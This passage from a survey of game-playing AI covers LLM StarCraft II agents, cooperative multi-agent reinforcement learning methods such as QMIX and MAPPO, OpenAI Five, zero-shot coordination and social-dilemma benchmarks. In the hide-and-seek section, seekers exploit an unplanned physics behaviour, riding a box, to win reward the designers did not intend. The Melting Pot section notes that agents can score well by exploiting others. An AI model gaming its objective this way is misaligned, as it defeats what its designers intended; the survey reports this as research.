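*Orak* also lets agents play each other, but only as Protoss, and it scores them by the difference in army size at the end rather than by who wins.

### Results against the built-in opponents

StarCraft II's built-in opponent has ten difficulty levels, and the top three cheat. The table gives win rates for Protoss agents against Zerg opponents. The first four rows come from Ahn and colleagues' comparison.

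| System | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextStarCraft II's agent (2024) | 55% | 8% | – | – |
| EpicStar (2025) | 67% | 30% | – | – |
| HEP (2025) | 75% | 75% | 25% | – |
| HIMA (2025) | 92% | 84% | 82% | 16% |
| StarEvolve, fine-tuned (2025) | – | 85% | 95% | – |

StarEvolve played 20 matches at each level, so its two results differ by two matches. Comparisons between papers are also shaky, because Ahn and colleagues list TextStarCraft II's 8% under level 6, while Shen and colleagues list it under "VeryHard", their name for level 7.

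HIMA, Ahn and colleagues' own system, was inspired by Marvin Minsky's 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, which explains intelligence as the product of many simple, specialised agents. Three small language models, trained on professional matches with different kinds of army, each propose a plan for the next three minutes and explain it. A fourth model, GPT-4o-mini, compares the proposals and combines them into one plan. It discards the plan and asks for new ones if more than 10 enemy units appear. Because each plan covers three minutes, HIMA made only 11 requests in a 20-minute match.

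A single larger model with the same planner won 20% of its matches at level 7, while the three specialists, which had fewer parameters in total, won 82%. The benefit depended on how the specialists divided the work. When Ahn and colleagues grouped the training matches by opening strategy instead of army type, the three-agent system won none of its matches at that level.

HIMA was much weaker with other races. As Terran against Terran, it won 4% of matches at level 5 and none at level 6. Ahn and colleagues suggest that Terran armies need more precise control than the study's environment allows.

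StarEvolve, which Shen and colleagues built for SC2Arena, gives every order in detail. One part plans in ordinary language, another turns the plan into exact commands, and checkers send back orders that are impossible or badly formed. With a small model, the full system won 55% of same-race matches at level 7. The win rate fell to 37% without the checkers, and to 2% without the checkers or the planner. Fine-tuning on selected moves from winning matches raised the full system's win rate from 55% to 73%. The paper describes this as self-improvement, but it also mentions distilling data from stronger models such as DeepSeek's, so the model may not have learned only from its own play.

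StarWM, a model that predicts the next five seconds of a match, helps an agent check a decision before acting. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that planned to build a supply depot, which raises the limit on army size. StarWM predicted that building the depot would leave the agent with 50 minerals and that it already had plenty of room for more units, so the agent trained a worker instead. In Terran matches on one map, adding StarWM raised win rates by 30%, 15% and 30% at levels 5, 6 and 7.

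StarWM predicted the player's own economy and buildings well, but its predictions of enemy unit positions were slightly worse than assuming that nothing would change. The gains therefore probably came more from better base management than from anticipating the opponent.

Memory could help an agent improve from one match to the next. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) argues that no agent for high-level strategy in games like StarCraft II had yet learned from its own matches in a structured way. StarEvolve's fine-tuning is at least a partial exception. EpicStar, listed in the table, comes from a 2025 workshop paper with the same title as the 2026 paper.

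### Writing the player in advance

A language model can also write a program that plays the game. *Compiled Agency* (2026) assigns the work of game AI researchers to coding agents, which are language models that write and run software. The games are StarCraft II, Civilization and a roguelike, which is a dungeon game with randomly generated levels.

A model that chooses each move can respond to situations nobody planned for, but every decision takes time and costs money. A finished program written by a coding agent can act on each of the roughly 13,000 steps in a 10-minute match without calling the model. Between matches, the agent can study the results, change the code and try again.

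During a match, such a program can adapt only in ways its author prepared for, like the handwritten bots of 2011. But a coding agent can rewrite it much faster than a person could. *JEV-Star* (2026) keeps a language model as the planner but aims for fast, low-cost control.

### What a win over the built-in opponent is worth

Beating level 7 takes far less skill than beating a Grandmaster. Before any league training, the TStarBot-X network trained on human games had won 90% of its matches against level 7, but it lost some matches to players ranked Platinum, three ranks below Grandmaster. AlphaStar's Protoss imitation network also beat level 7 in nearly every match. But by Blizzard's formula, a player with the average ladder rating of AlphaStar's imitation networks would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of beating AlphaStar's final Zerg agent.

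HIMA and StarEvolve have similar win rates at level 7, but these don't place them at Platinum or any other rank. The built-in opponent follows a script, so an agent can beat it repeatedly with one plan that a person would soon learn to stop. At levels 8 to 10 the opponent cheats but still follows a script, so HIMA's few wins at level 10 don't establish a rank either.

These results don't show the upper limit of what language models can do either. HIMA and the fine-tuned version of StarEvolve used small models that were well behind the best ones by 2026. To compare a newer system with AlphaStar, researchers would need to test it against ranked human players without pausing the game, and give those players enough games to look for weaknesses.

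## Training a team that shares one reward

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), each unit is a separate agent that sees other units only within a distance of nine and can shoot enemies only within six. It observes the position, health and type of the units it sees, but it can't distinguish a teammate out of sight from a dead one. At each step the unit moves in one of four directions, stops, or attacks an enemy in range. Samvelyan and colleagues turned off the game's automatic return fire for these units, so the agents also have to learn to shoot back.

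The challenge has 14 battles. In some, the two sides have equal forces, and in others the enemy has more units. A few require a particular trick. For example, three Stalkers can beat five Zealots only by "kiting", alternately retreating and shooting so that the Zealots never catch them. The team receives points for damage, plus 10 for each kill and 200 for winning, all scaled so that a perfect battle earns about 20.

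### Credit and moving targets

Suppose three Marines kill an enemy while a fourth runs in circles. All four receive the same reward, so a plain policy-gradient update makes running in circles more likely too.

Most early methods for SMAC used Q-learning. For each action, the agent's network estimates Q, the expected return from taking that action now and the best actions afterwards. Training moves Q towards the reward plus the discounted Q of the best next action. The agent takes the action with the highest Q, except for some random exploration.

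In independent Q-learning, each unit does this alone and treats its teammates as part of the environment. But the teammates are learning too. In the earlier game, two units earn 2 each for both firing at the tank, 1 each for both firing at the marine, and nothing if they split. While unit 2 fires at the marine 80% of the time, firing at the marine is worth 0.8 to unit 1 and firing at the tank is worth 0.4. If unit 2 switches to firing at the tank 80% of the time, those values become 0.2 and 1.6. Unit 1's estimates are now wrong even though the rules haven't changed, and as it corrects them, it changes the values that unit 2 is learning. Independent Q-learning is therefore not guaranteed to converge, even with unlimited exploration.

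A single learner that controls all the units avoids this problem but has too many choices. In the battle of 27 Marines against 30, each Marine has up to 35 actions, so the team can have more than 10^41 combinations of actions. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning (2017)* found both approaches unsatisfactory.

### Training together and acting apart

Training takes place in a simulator that tracks everything on the map, so the learning algorithm can use every unit's observations, as long as each unit's finished policy needs only its own. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution. AlphaStar similarly used the opponent's observations during training.

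Value decomposition applies the idea to Q-learning. It estimates the value of the whole team's action as a sum:

Q_tot = Q_1 + Q_2 + … + Q_n

Each Q_i depends only on what unit i has observed and done. Training compares Q_tot with the team's reward and adjusts all the Q_i together. The team's best action is then the combination of each unit's own best action.

The sum also helps with credit assignment. Suppose unit 1's shot adds 3 to the team's return and nothing unit 2 does has any effect. If unit 2 learned independently, it would see a return of 3 when unit 1 fired and 0 otherwise, and might credit the 3 to whatever it was doing at the time. With the sum, Q_1 can account for the whole difference, which leaves no error to train Q_2 on. *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023) describes this as giving each agent credit according to how well its situation and action predict the team's return.

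But a sum can't represent teamwork that is worth more than its parts. Suppose a game pays 0 if neither unit attacks, 1 if one does and 8 if both do. The closest sum estimates these payoffs as −1.5, 2.5 and 6.5. If the team could instead take a guaranteed 7, it would wrongly choose the 7. Value decomposition made this mistake when Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018) trained it on a similar game in *QMIX*.

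QMIX replaces the sum with a neural network that mixes the individual values, subject to one condition:

∂Q_tot/∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every unit i

In QMIX, raising one unit's value must never lower the team's value. The mixing network meets this condition because none of its weights is negative. A second network sets those weights from the full state of the battle, so a unit's value can count for more in some situations than in others. A plain sum also meets the condition, as *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, so QMIX can represent everything that value decomposition can.

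The condition lets each unit choose its action alone. If the team starts from any combination of actions and unit 1 switches to the action with its highest Q_1, Q_1 rises or stays the same, so Q_tot can't fall. The same is true as each of the other units switches in turn. Once every unit has switched to its own highest-valued action, Q_tot is at least as high as it was for the starting combination. This holds for any starting combination, so no combination has a higher Q_tot. For the 27 Marines, finding the team's best action requires at most 27 × 35 = 945 values instead of 10^41. After training, the units no longer need the mixing network.

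### A game that QMIX gets wrong

The condition fails when a unit's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same moment. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, used this game, in which both units receive the payoff shown:

| | Unit 2: A | Unit 2: B | Unit 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unit 1: A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Unit 1: B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Unit 1: C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The best result is for both to choose A. But early in training, a unit's partner acts more or less at random, and against a random partner the averages are

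- for A, (8 − 12 − 12) / 3 = −5.3
- for B or C, (−12 + 0 + 0) / 3 = −4

Each unit therefore learns to avoid A, which makes A an even worse choice for the other. If the partner chooses A with probability p, then A is worth 20p − 12 and B is worth −12p, so A is better only when p is above 37.5%. A random partner chooses A only 33% of the time, so the team ends up with a reward of 0.

A further problem is that QMIX can't represent this table. Switching from B to A gains 20 if the partner plays A and loses 12 if the partner plays B, but QMIX doesn't allow the same switch to raise the reward in one case and lower it in the other. Son and colleagues trained both methods for 20,000 steps with random actions, so if either failed, it wasn't because it hadn't tried the best pair.

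| | Actual payoff | Value decomposition's estimate | QMIX's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 8 | −5.4 | −8.1 |
| Only one chooses A | −12 | −4.7 to −3.9 | −8.1 |
| Neither chooses A | 0 | −3.6 to −3.0 | 0.0 |

QMIX's −8.1 is close to −8, the average of the five outcomes in which at least one unit chooses A.

QMIX can fail to rank the best combination of actions highest. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, attribute this to the equal weight that QMIX gives to errors on every combination. Their version gives full weight to errors on combinations that the network underestimates and less weight to errors on the others. They prove that, in an idealised setting, the best combination ranks highest if the weight on the others is small enough.

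Equal weights can't fully explain the wrong choice in this game. Estimates of 8 for the best pair and −6 for the other eight would satisfy QMIX's condition, with a total squared error of 288. Estimates of −8 and 0, roughly what QMIX learned, have an error of 320. Training didn't reach the better fit, which would have led to the right choice, probably because A looked worse from the start. If the best pair paid 6 instead of 8, the second error would fall to 259, below 288, and equal weights would favour the wrong choice.

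The same thing happens in less artificial tasks. In Son and colleagues' hunting game, the team received a reward of 1 when two or more predators caught the prey together and a penalty when one caught it alone. With four predators and a large penalty, teams trained with either value decomposition or QMIX learned to run away from the prey.

QTRAN, which Son and colleagues designed to avoid these limits, solved the three-by-three game and did much better at hunting. But Samvelyan and colleagues found that on SMAC it did badly in a battle between equal forces, where QMIX won 97% of the time. SMAC's battles rarely penalize a unit for acting alone as harshly as the three-by-three game does, because the damage a unit deals usually counts whatever its teammates do. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes these rewards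 as nearly monotonic, meaning they almost fit QMIX's condition. The paper's method for escaping QMIX's limit won about as often as QMIX did on SMAC's successor.

### Simpler methods catch up

In Samvelyan and colleagues' 2019 results, QMIX performed best overall and COMA, a policy-gradient method, performed worst. These results suggested that policy gradients needed too much data for team problems.

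Yu, Velu and colleagues tested that belief in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (2021). They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. In their multi-agent version, MAPPO, the network that estimates results receives information about the whole battle during training. In the independent version, IPPO, it receives only one unit's observations. The table gives win rates in percent.

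| Battle | Independent Q-learning, 2019 | Value decomposition, 2019 | QMIX, 2019 | QMIX, 2021 | IPPO, 2021 | MAPPO, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots on each side | 75 | 97 | 99 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 Marines v. 6 Marines | 49 | 70 | 70 | 76 | 88 | 89 |
| 27 Marines v. 30 Marines | 0 | 0 | 49 | 39 | 70 | 94 |
| 10 mixed units v. 12 | 0 | 1 | 69 | 88 | 87 | 91 |
| 6 Hydralisks v. 8 Zealots | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 84 | 88 |
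| 6 Zealots v. 24 Zerglings | 0 | 0 | 1 | 84 | 98 | 100 |

In the last battle, the Zealots have to block a narrow passage. QMIX's win rate there rose from 1% to 84% after Yu and colleagues tuned its settings and trained it for up to 10 million steps. Some of the apparent differences between methods in 2019 therefore came from tuning and training.

IPPO's results are harder to explain with the theory, since its units learn independently and changes in one unit's policy should disrupt the others' learning. This may not happen because PPO changes each policy slowly, giving teammates time to adapt. The units also share one set of network weights. But IPPO was less reliable in some battles. With the Hydralisks, its win rate had a standard deviation of 33 points between training runs, compared with 4 for MAPPO.

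MAPPO also outperformed QMIX outside StarCraft. In six simulated football exercises, it succeeded in 66% to 95% of attempts, while QMIX succeeded in at most 16%.

### Winning without seeing the enemy

By 2022 the best methods won nearly every game in most of the battles. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) showed that many of these wins required less information than people had assumed. They trained units that received only their own identity number and the time step. In four battles, including the one with 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots on each side, these blind units did as well under MAPPO as units that could see enemies and teammates. They did much worse in some other battles, but either MAPPO or QMIX could teach them a good policy in all but four of the battles.

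Memorising a sequence of moves worked because every battle started with the same units in the same places, against a scripted enemy. Most units could also see what they needed despite their limited view, because they could see further than they could shoot and both sides started close together.

SMACv2, the replacement, draws a new team at random for every battle. Each Terran unit, for instance, has a 45% chance of being a Marine, a 45% chance of being a Marauder and a 10% chance of being a Medivac, which heals others, according to *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Starting positions are random too. In some battles the sides mirror each other across the map, and in others the enemy surrounds the team. Units also have more realistic sight and attack ranges.

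Blind units failed on every SMACv2 map. QMIX and MAPPO did reasonably well when the two sides were equal in number but rarely won with 20 units against 23. QMIX generally did better, although MAPPO was still improving in several battles when training stopped at 10 million steps. MAPPO and IPPO performed almost identically, so information about the whole battle again seemed to add little.

Ellis and colleagues also built a harder version in which units do depend on one another's information. Only the first unit to spot an enemy can be sure of seeing it afterwards. In the recommended setting, its teammates never see that enemy, even at close range. QMIX and MAPPO struggled in this version, although they came close to solving some of the same battles when every unit could see normally.

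### The benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still test new methods on both versions of the challenge and keep reporting gains. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports its clearest gains on SMACv2. *MAGIC* (2026) reports the highest win rates among the six methods it compares, but the results it gives for MAPPO are often lower than those Yu and colleagues published five years earlier.

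| Battle | MAPPO in Yu and colleagues (%) | MAPPO in *MAGIC* (%) | *MAGIC*'s own method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Marines v. 6 Marines | 89 | 91 | 96 |
| 10 mixed units v. 12 | 91 | 81 | 87 |
| 6 Hydralisks v. 8 Zealots | 88 | 71 | 85 |
| 6 Zealots v. 24 Zerglings | 100 | 55 | 83 |
| SMACv2, 5 Protoss units on each side | – | 48 | 67 |

The new method beats the 2021 MAPPO results in only one of the four older battles. The two papers may have used different settings or amounts of training, so the table doesn't establish which method is better. Still, a gain over a paper's own baseline isn't necessarily a gain over the best earlier result. The SMACv2 battle leaves more room for improvement.

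The choice of battles matters too. *Overcoming Environmental Meta-Stationarity in MARL via Adaptive Curriculum and Counterfactual Group Advantage* (2025) counts between 4 and 11 maps in earlier papers and uses nearly 20. The reward matters even more. When *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) tested IPPO with a sparse reward, without the usual points for damage and kills, IPPO never won in three of the original battles, including three Marines against three, which it had won every time with the usual reward.

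*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) notes that SMACv2 came without a way to measure how much units depend on information that only a teammate has, and proposes tests for this. Other researchers have added battles that call for communication. In one, from *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a team of one Overseer (a flying scout) and ten exploding Banelings faces a single Roach.

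### Capture the Flag

SMAC's enemy follows a script, so a team can stop improving once it finds a plan that works. Competition between learning teams removes that limit. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in the shooting game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry off each other's flag, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Each match uses a new, randomly generated map.

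Unlike QMIX's units, these agents learned separately, without sharing observations even in training. Each received only the image on its own screen and the points it scored. Matchmaking drew teammates and opponents of similar skill from the population, which kept the results uncertain enough to learn from and made each agent play with many different partners.

A five-minute match contains thousands of actions, and a win or loss gives little information about which ones helped. Each agent therefore had its own internal reward, which assigned a value to each event that scores points, such as capturing a flag. Reinforcement learning improved each agent's play according to this reward. Population-based training, a slower process, adjusted the reward values by comparing how often agents won and replacing weak agents with altered copies of stronger ones. For example, if an agent with a large reward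 for tagging opponents kept losing, a copy of a better agent with slightly different reward values could replace it.

An agent trained by self-play on wins and losses alone learned nothing, and one with hand-designed rewards stopped improving below the level of strong human players. A pair of the full agents captured, on average, 16 more flags per match than a pair of people experienced in such games. Part of the advantage came from faster reactions and better accuracy. The agents reacted to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds, against 559 for people, and 80% of their tags hit, against 48% for people. When the researchers lowered the agents' accuracy to about the human level, the agents still won more often than people did.

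Jaderberg and colleagues also let two professional game testers play the same pair of agents repeatedly. After 12 hours of practice, the testers won 25% of matches and drew 6%. This result is better evidence of robustness than AlphaStar's ladder test, although far more effort went into attacking KataGo.

### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy a structure in each other's base. OpenAI Five, described in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), controlled each hero with a copy of the same 159-million-parameter network. Dota teams share their vision, so the five copies received nearly identical observations, and each had an additional input that identified its hero. Shared vision made teamwork easier than in SMAC, where every unit sees something different. But matches were long, typically lasting 45 minutes and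 about 20,000 steps.

OpenAI Five also earned rewards for events such as collecting resources, which the designers set by hand. To discourage heroes from competing for these, OpenAI blended each hero's own reward, ρ_i, with the team's average, ρ̄:

r_i = (1 − τ) ρ_i + τ ρ̄

OpenAI raised τ, a setting it called "team spirit", during training. If one hero earns 10 and the other four earn nothing, the average is 2.

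| Team spirit τ | Reward for the hero who earned 10 | Reward for each teammate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

A low setting makes it clear whose action earned the reward, which helps untrained agents learn basic skills. But it gives a hero no reason to leave gold for a teammate who could use it better. At a setting of 1, only the team's total matters, and the credit assignment problem returns in full.

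Training ran for ten months. The game and the program kept changing, so OpenAI transferred the network to new versions more than twenty times instead of starting again. On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none. The match used only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and excluded some items.

OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, partly to see whether unusual strategies could beat it consistently. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, counting as wins the 3,140 that people abandoned. Excluding those, it won 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 wins against it, so at least one team beat it more than once.

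### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, used a much simpler reward. Hiders scored when no seeker could see any of them, and seekers scored when they could see at least one. The simulated playground contained boxes and ramps that agents could move or lock in place, and the hiders had some time to prepare while the seekers stood still. There was no reward for using the objects, but the two sides went through six phases:

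1. The seekers learned to chase the hiders, who learned to run away.
2. The hiders built shelters from boxes and locked them in place.
3. The seekers pushed ramps against the shelters and climbed over the walls.
4. The hiders locked the ramps before the seekers could reach them.
5. The seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then rode the box to the shelter.
6. The hiders locked all the boxes before the seekers could move.

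Each new strategy gave the other side a new problem to solve, so designers didn't have to write progressively harder tasks. OpenAI's researchers had not planned for the fifth phase. The simulation let an agent stand on a box and push it, moving both across the floor. The reward depended only on who could see whom, so riding a box earned as much reward as any strategy the designers had intended.

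## Cooperating with strangers and rivals

QMIX and MAPPO train all members of a team together, so each unit can rely on habits its teammates learned in the same training run. A stranger won't share those habits, even if it learned the same game with the same algorithm. The break-even guarantee that an equilibrium gives in symmetric two-player zero-sum games doesn't carry over to cooperative games. In the earlier game of choosing a target, suppose one unit has learned to fire at the tank and a unit from another laboratory has learned to fire at the marine. They earn nothing together because each is playing its part of a different equilibrium.

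Zero-shot coordination is the problem of working well with a partner at the first meeting, without having trained together or agreed on a plan.

### The lever game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they choose different levers, they score nothing.

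In self-play, both players learn to pick the same one of the nine levers that pay 1, and it doesn't matter which. But nothing distinguishes these levers, and the players have no shared names, numbers or positions (such as "leftmost") to help them agree on one. Agents from separate training runs therefore pick the same lever about one time in nine and average 0.11 points.

A player who expects this would choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that differs from the others. A partner who reasons the same way will choose it too, so they match every time. Value decomposition, or any other method that maximises the score of a team trained together, would never choose that lever.

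### Other-Play

Other-Play builds this reasoning into training. It needs a list of the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling states and actions that leave the game unchanged. If φ is a relabelling drawn at random from this list, and J is the average score of a pair, training looks for the policies π₁ and π₂ that maximise

E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

A pair that always pulls the same 1-point lever now averages only 0.11, because relabelling moves the partner's choice to any of the nine 1-point levers with equal probability. Relabelling never moves the 0.9 lever, so a pair that pulls it scores 0.9. Hu and colleagues proved that if one agent's developer uses Other-Play, the partner's developer can't do better with any other learning rule. Two companies could therefore agree on the method without showing each other their agents.

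The team tested it on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They use a limited supply of hints to tell each other the colours or numbers of their cards, and try to build five coloured stacks in order, for up to 25 points. Swapping the colours doesn't change the game, so during training each agent saw its own random relabelling of them. A private code such as "a red hint means discard your first card" would fail because the partner would see a hint about some other colour.

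For each method, the team trained 12 agents separately and then paired them with one another.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with training partners are almost identical, so they don't predict the difference in the last column. The card-prediction task, in which agents learn to judge whether each of their cards is playable, also helped a lot, because it encourages them to act on what they know about the cards.

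Other-Play can't remove every private code. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Relabelling the colours doesn't change that code, and the agent was the worst partner in its group.

Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts, to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. Two people played each deck, one with each agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent, compared with 85% with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

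The self-play agent in this test averaged a score of 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random numbers used in training, so it was not an outlier among programs. Good scores with such similar agents are therefore weak evidence that an agent will play well with people.

Other-Play also needs someone to supply the symmetries. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), Cui, Hu and colleagues note that finding symmetries is computationally hard. They avoid using them by training a hierarchy in which each level learns to respond to the level below. Hu and colleagues had tried this without success, but it became competitive when Cui and colleagues trained all the levels together. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) still uses symmetries but learns them, including some that do more than change labels.

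### Practising with varied partners

An agent can also practise with many different partners, as the Capture the Flag agents did. Much of this work uses Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and serve onion soup. Researchers first produce a population of partners, then train a single agent with partners drawn from it.

The methods differ mainly in how they make the partners vary. According to *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025), MEP adds a reward for varied behaviour, while HSP gives partners different preferences by rewarding them for particular events. An HSP partner might, for instance, be rewarded for carrying onions and leave the plates to someone else.

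Tests with people give these agents some support. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) exposed its agent to varied and often poor partners, and reports fewer collisions with human players per soup delivered in Overcooked. Human-AI pairs still generally scored lower than pairs of AIs, which the paper attributes to participants' differing experience with the game. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners. Its agent outperformed earlier methods when paired with other agents in the five standard kitchens, and when paired with people in the two kitchens used for human tests.

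But better scores in Overcooked may have little to do with agreeing on conventions. An agent might fail with an unfamiliar partner because that partner has left a plate somewhere its training partner never did. Training with varied partners and varied kitchens would both help with that. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) added such situations to training, and most of the failures disappeared. They concluded that the original game is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination, and built a version in which partners have to work out a way of communicating as they play.

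### Language models and private conventions

A language model has read about many human conventions, so it might be expected to coordinate with strangers more easily. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this with nine small cooperative games. In one of them, Alice sees whether an animal is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one costs them 10. Alice has three options:

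- remove the wall between Bob and the animal, which costs 5 points and leaves the pair with a certain 5
- switch a light on or leave it off as a free signal, which earns 10 if Bob reads it correctly
- end the game at once for 1 point

The signal is worth 10 to a pair with an agreed code. If Alice and Bob are strangers, Bob has only a 50% chance of reading it correctly, so guessing from it averages zero and Alice should remove the wall.

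In one match, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, recognised that any code was arbitrary but still chose "on" to mean cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took dog to be the natural meaning. Gemini used its code consistently enough to do well with a copy of itself, but this consistency didn't help it with other models. Changing the signals to a red and a blue light also changed how often models removed the wall, although the payoffs were the same.

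Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played the best strategy. Among newer models, more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 more likely to remove the wall, while GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2 had. More capable models therefore don't reliably coordinate better.

Models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 had removed the wall in about 75% of cases, but with this information it did so in about 5%. Otherwise, it turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information.

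To fix this, Hayler and colleagues give every agent a short statement of general coordination principles. With it, the models consistently removed the wall and collected their 5 points. The statement also helped in several of the other games, and principles found by an automatic search could outperform handwritten ones. As with Other-Play, though, the developers still have to agree on something in advance, in this case the text.

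### Dilemmas that unfold over time

In all these games, the partners want the same result. In a mixed-motive game such as the earlier truce game, an agent can understand its partner perfectly and still do better by betraying it. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, describe such games with four payoffs: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator, and S for cooperating with a defector. A game is a social dilemma if

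R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S

The truce game, with R = 3, P = 1, T = 5 and S = 0, meets all of these conditions. In a payoff table, cooperating and defecting are single choices that are equally easy to carry out, but in a sequential social dilemma, agents have to learn a whole course of action for either one.

Leibo and colleagues studied two such games. In Gathering, two players collect apples that grow back after a delay. A player can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a while. Hits earn no reward, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey, and both receive a larger reward if they are close together when one catches it.

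Agents in Gathering learned to fire more when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for longer. Wolves hunted together more when the bonus for doing so was larger or when they could share it from further apart. The team also changed the agents themselves.

| Change to the agents | Effect in Gathering | Effect in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| More weight on future rewards | More firing | More hunting alone |
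| More stored experience to learn from | Less firing | Less hunting alone |
| Larger neural network | More firing | Less hunting alone |

Patient agents probably fired more because the benefit of firing comes later, when the rival is gone. Larger networks could learn the harder skill in each game. Aiming at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, but hunting with a partner is harder than hunting alone, so network size had opposite effects on cooperation in the two games.

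To compare the games with ordinary payoff tables, the team played policies trained in peaceful and in aggressive conditions against one another and recorded the average rewards. Both games produced prisoner's dilemmas, so a payoff table could not have predicted that network size would have opposite effects in the two games. Each agent learned independently and treated the other as part of its surroundings, so the results don't show what agents would do if they could reason about each other's learning.

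### Scoring an agent among unfamiliar populations

An agent that cooperates with its training partners may be easy for others to exploit. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, built a test for this. Melting Pot has 21 games and more than 80 test scenarios, each of which combines a game with background players that the tested agents never met in training. The tests come in three forms:

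- Resident: agents under test outnumber the background players. This shows whether their cooperation survives a few outsiders.
- Visitor: background players are in the majority, and the newcomer has to adapt to their customs.
- Universalization: one policy controls every player, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

A maker of self-driving cars would need all three, because its cars might be a small minority on the road one year and most of the traffic a few years later.

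The score starts from the average reward of the tested agents alone. Melting Pot then rescales it so that the worst agent on a scenario gets 0 and the best gets 1:

score = (reward − worst) / (best − worst)

The worst agent is often one that acts at random, and the best is often one trained directly on the test scenario. If these earn 10 and 60, an agent that earns 35 scores 0.5. Since the background players' rewards don't count, an agent can score well by taking from them. Leibo and colleagues therefore also report how the background players fare.

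Researchers trained ordinary agents, each rewarded for its own results, and "prosocial" agents that shared their rewards. In a stag hunt, where hunting together earns the highest reward but fails if the partner backs out, two of the prosocial types did about as well as their ordinary versions in training. They were closer to random play in the test scenarios, because they had learned only to cooperate and defectors exploited them. But in Clean Up, where some agents must stop picking berries to clean a polluted river, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random.

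Neither reward worked everywhere, so a good agent has to cooperate with some players but not others. In a game about running chemical reactions, one group did well in training by dividing up the work, but a population made up of copies of a single specialist did badly in the universalization test. *Beyond the high score* (2025) uses the results of a later Melting Pot contest to estimate the entries' separate cooperative abilities. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) extends tests of social dilemmas to environments that keep changing.

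### Shaping how an opponent learns

Reciprocity is one way to cooperate without being exploited. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Ordinary reinforcement learners rarely learn to reciprocate, because each treats the other's policy as fixed. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method that accounts for how the learner's policy changes what the other player learns next.

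An invented example shows how it works. Player 2 does player 1 a favour with probability y, and player 1 returns a favour with probability x. A favour is worth 3 to the player who receives it and costs the other 1. The players' average results are

V₁ = 3y − xy
V₂ = 3xy − y

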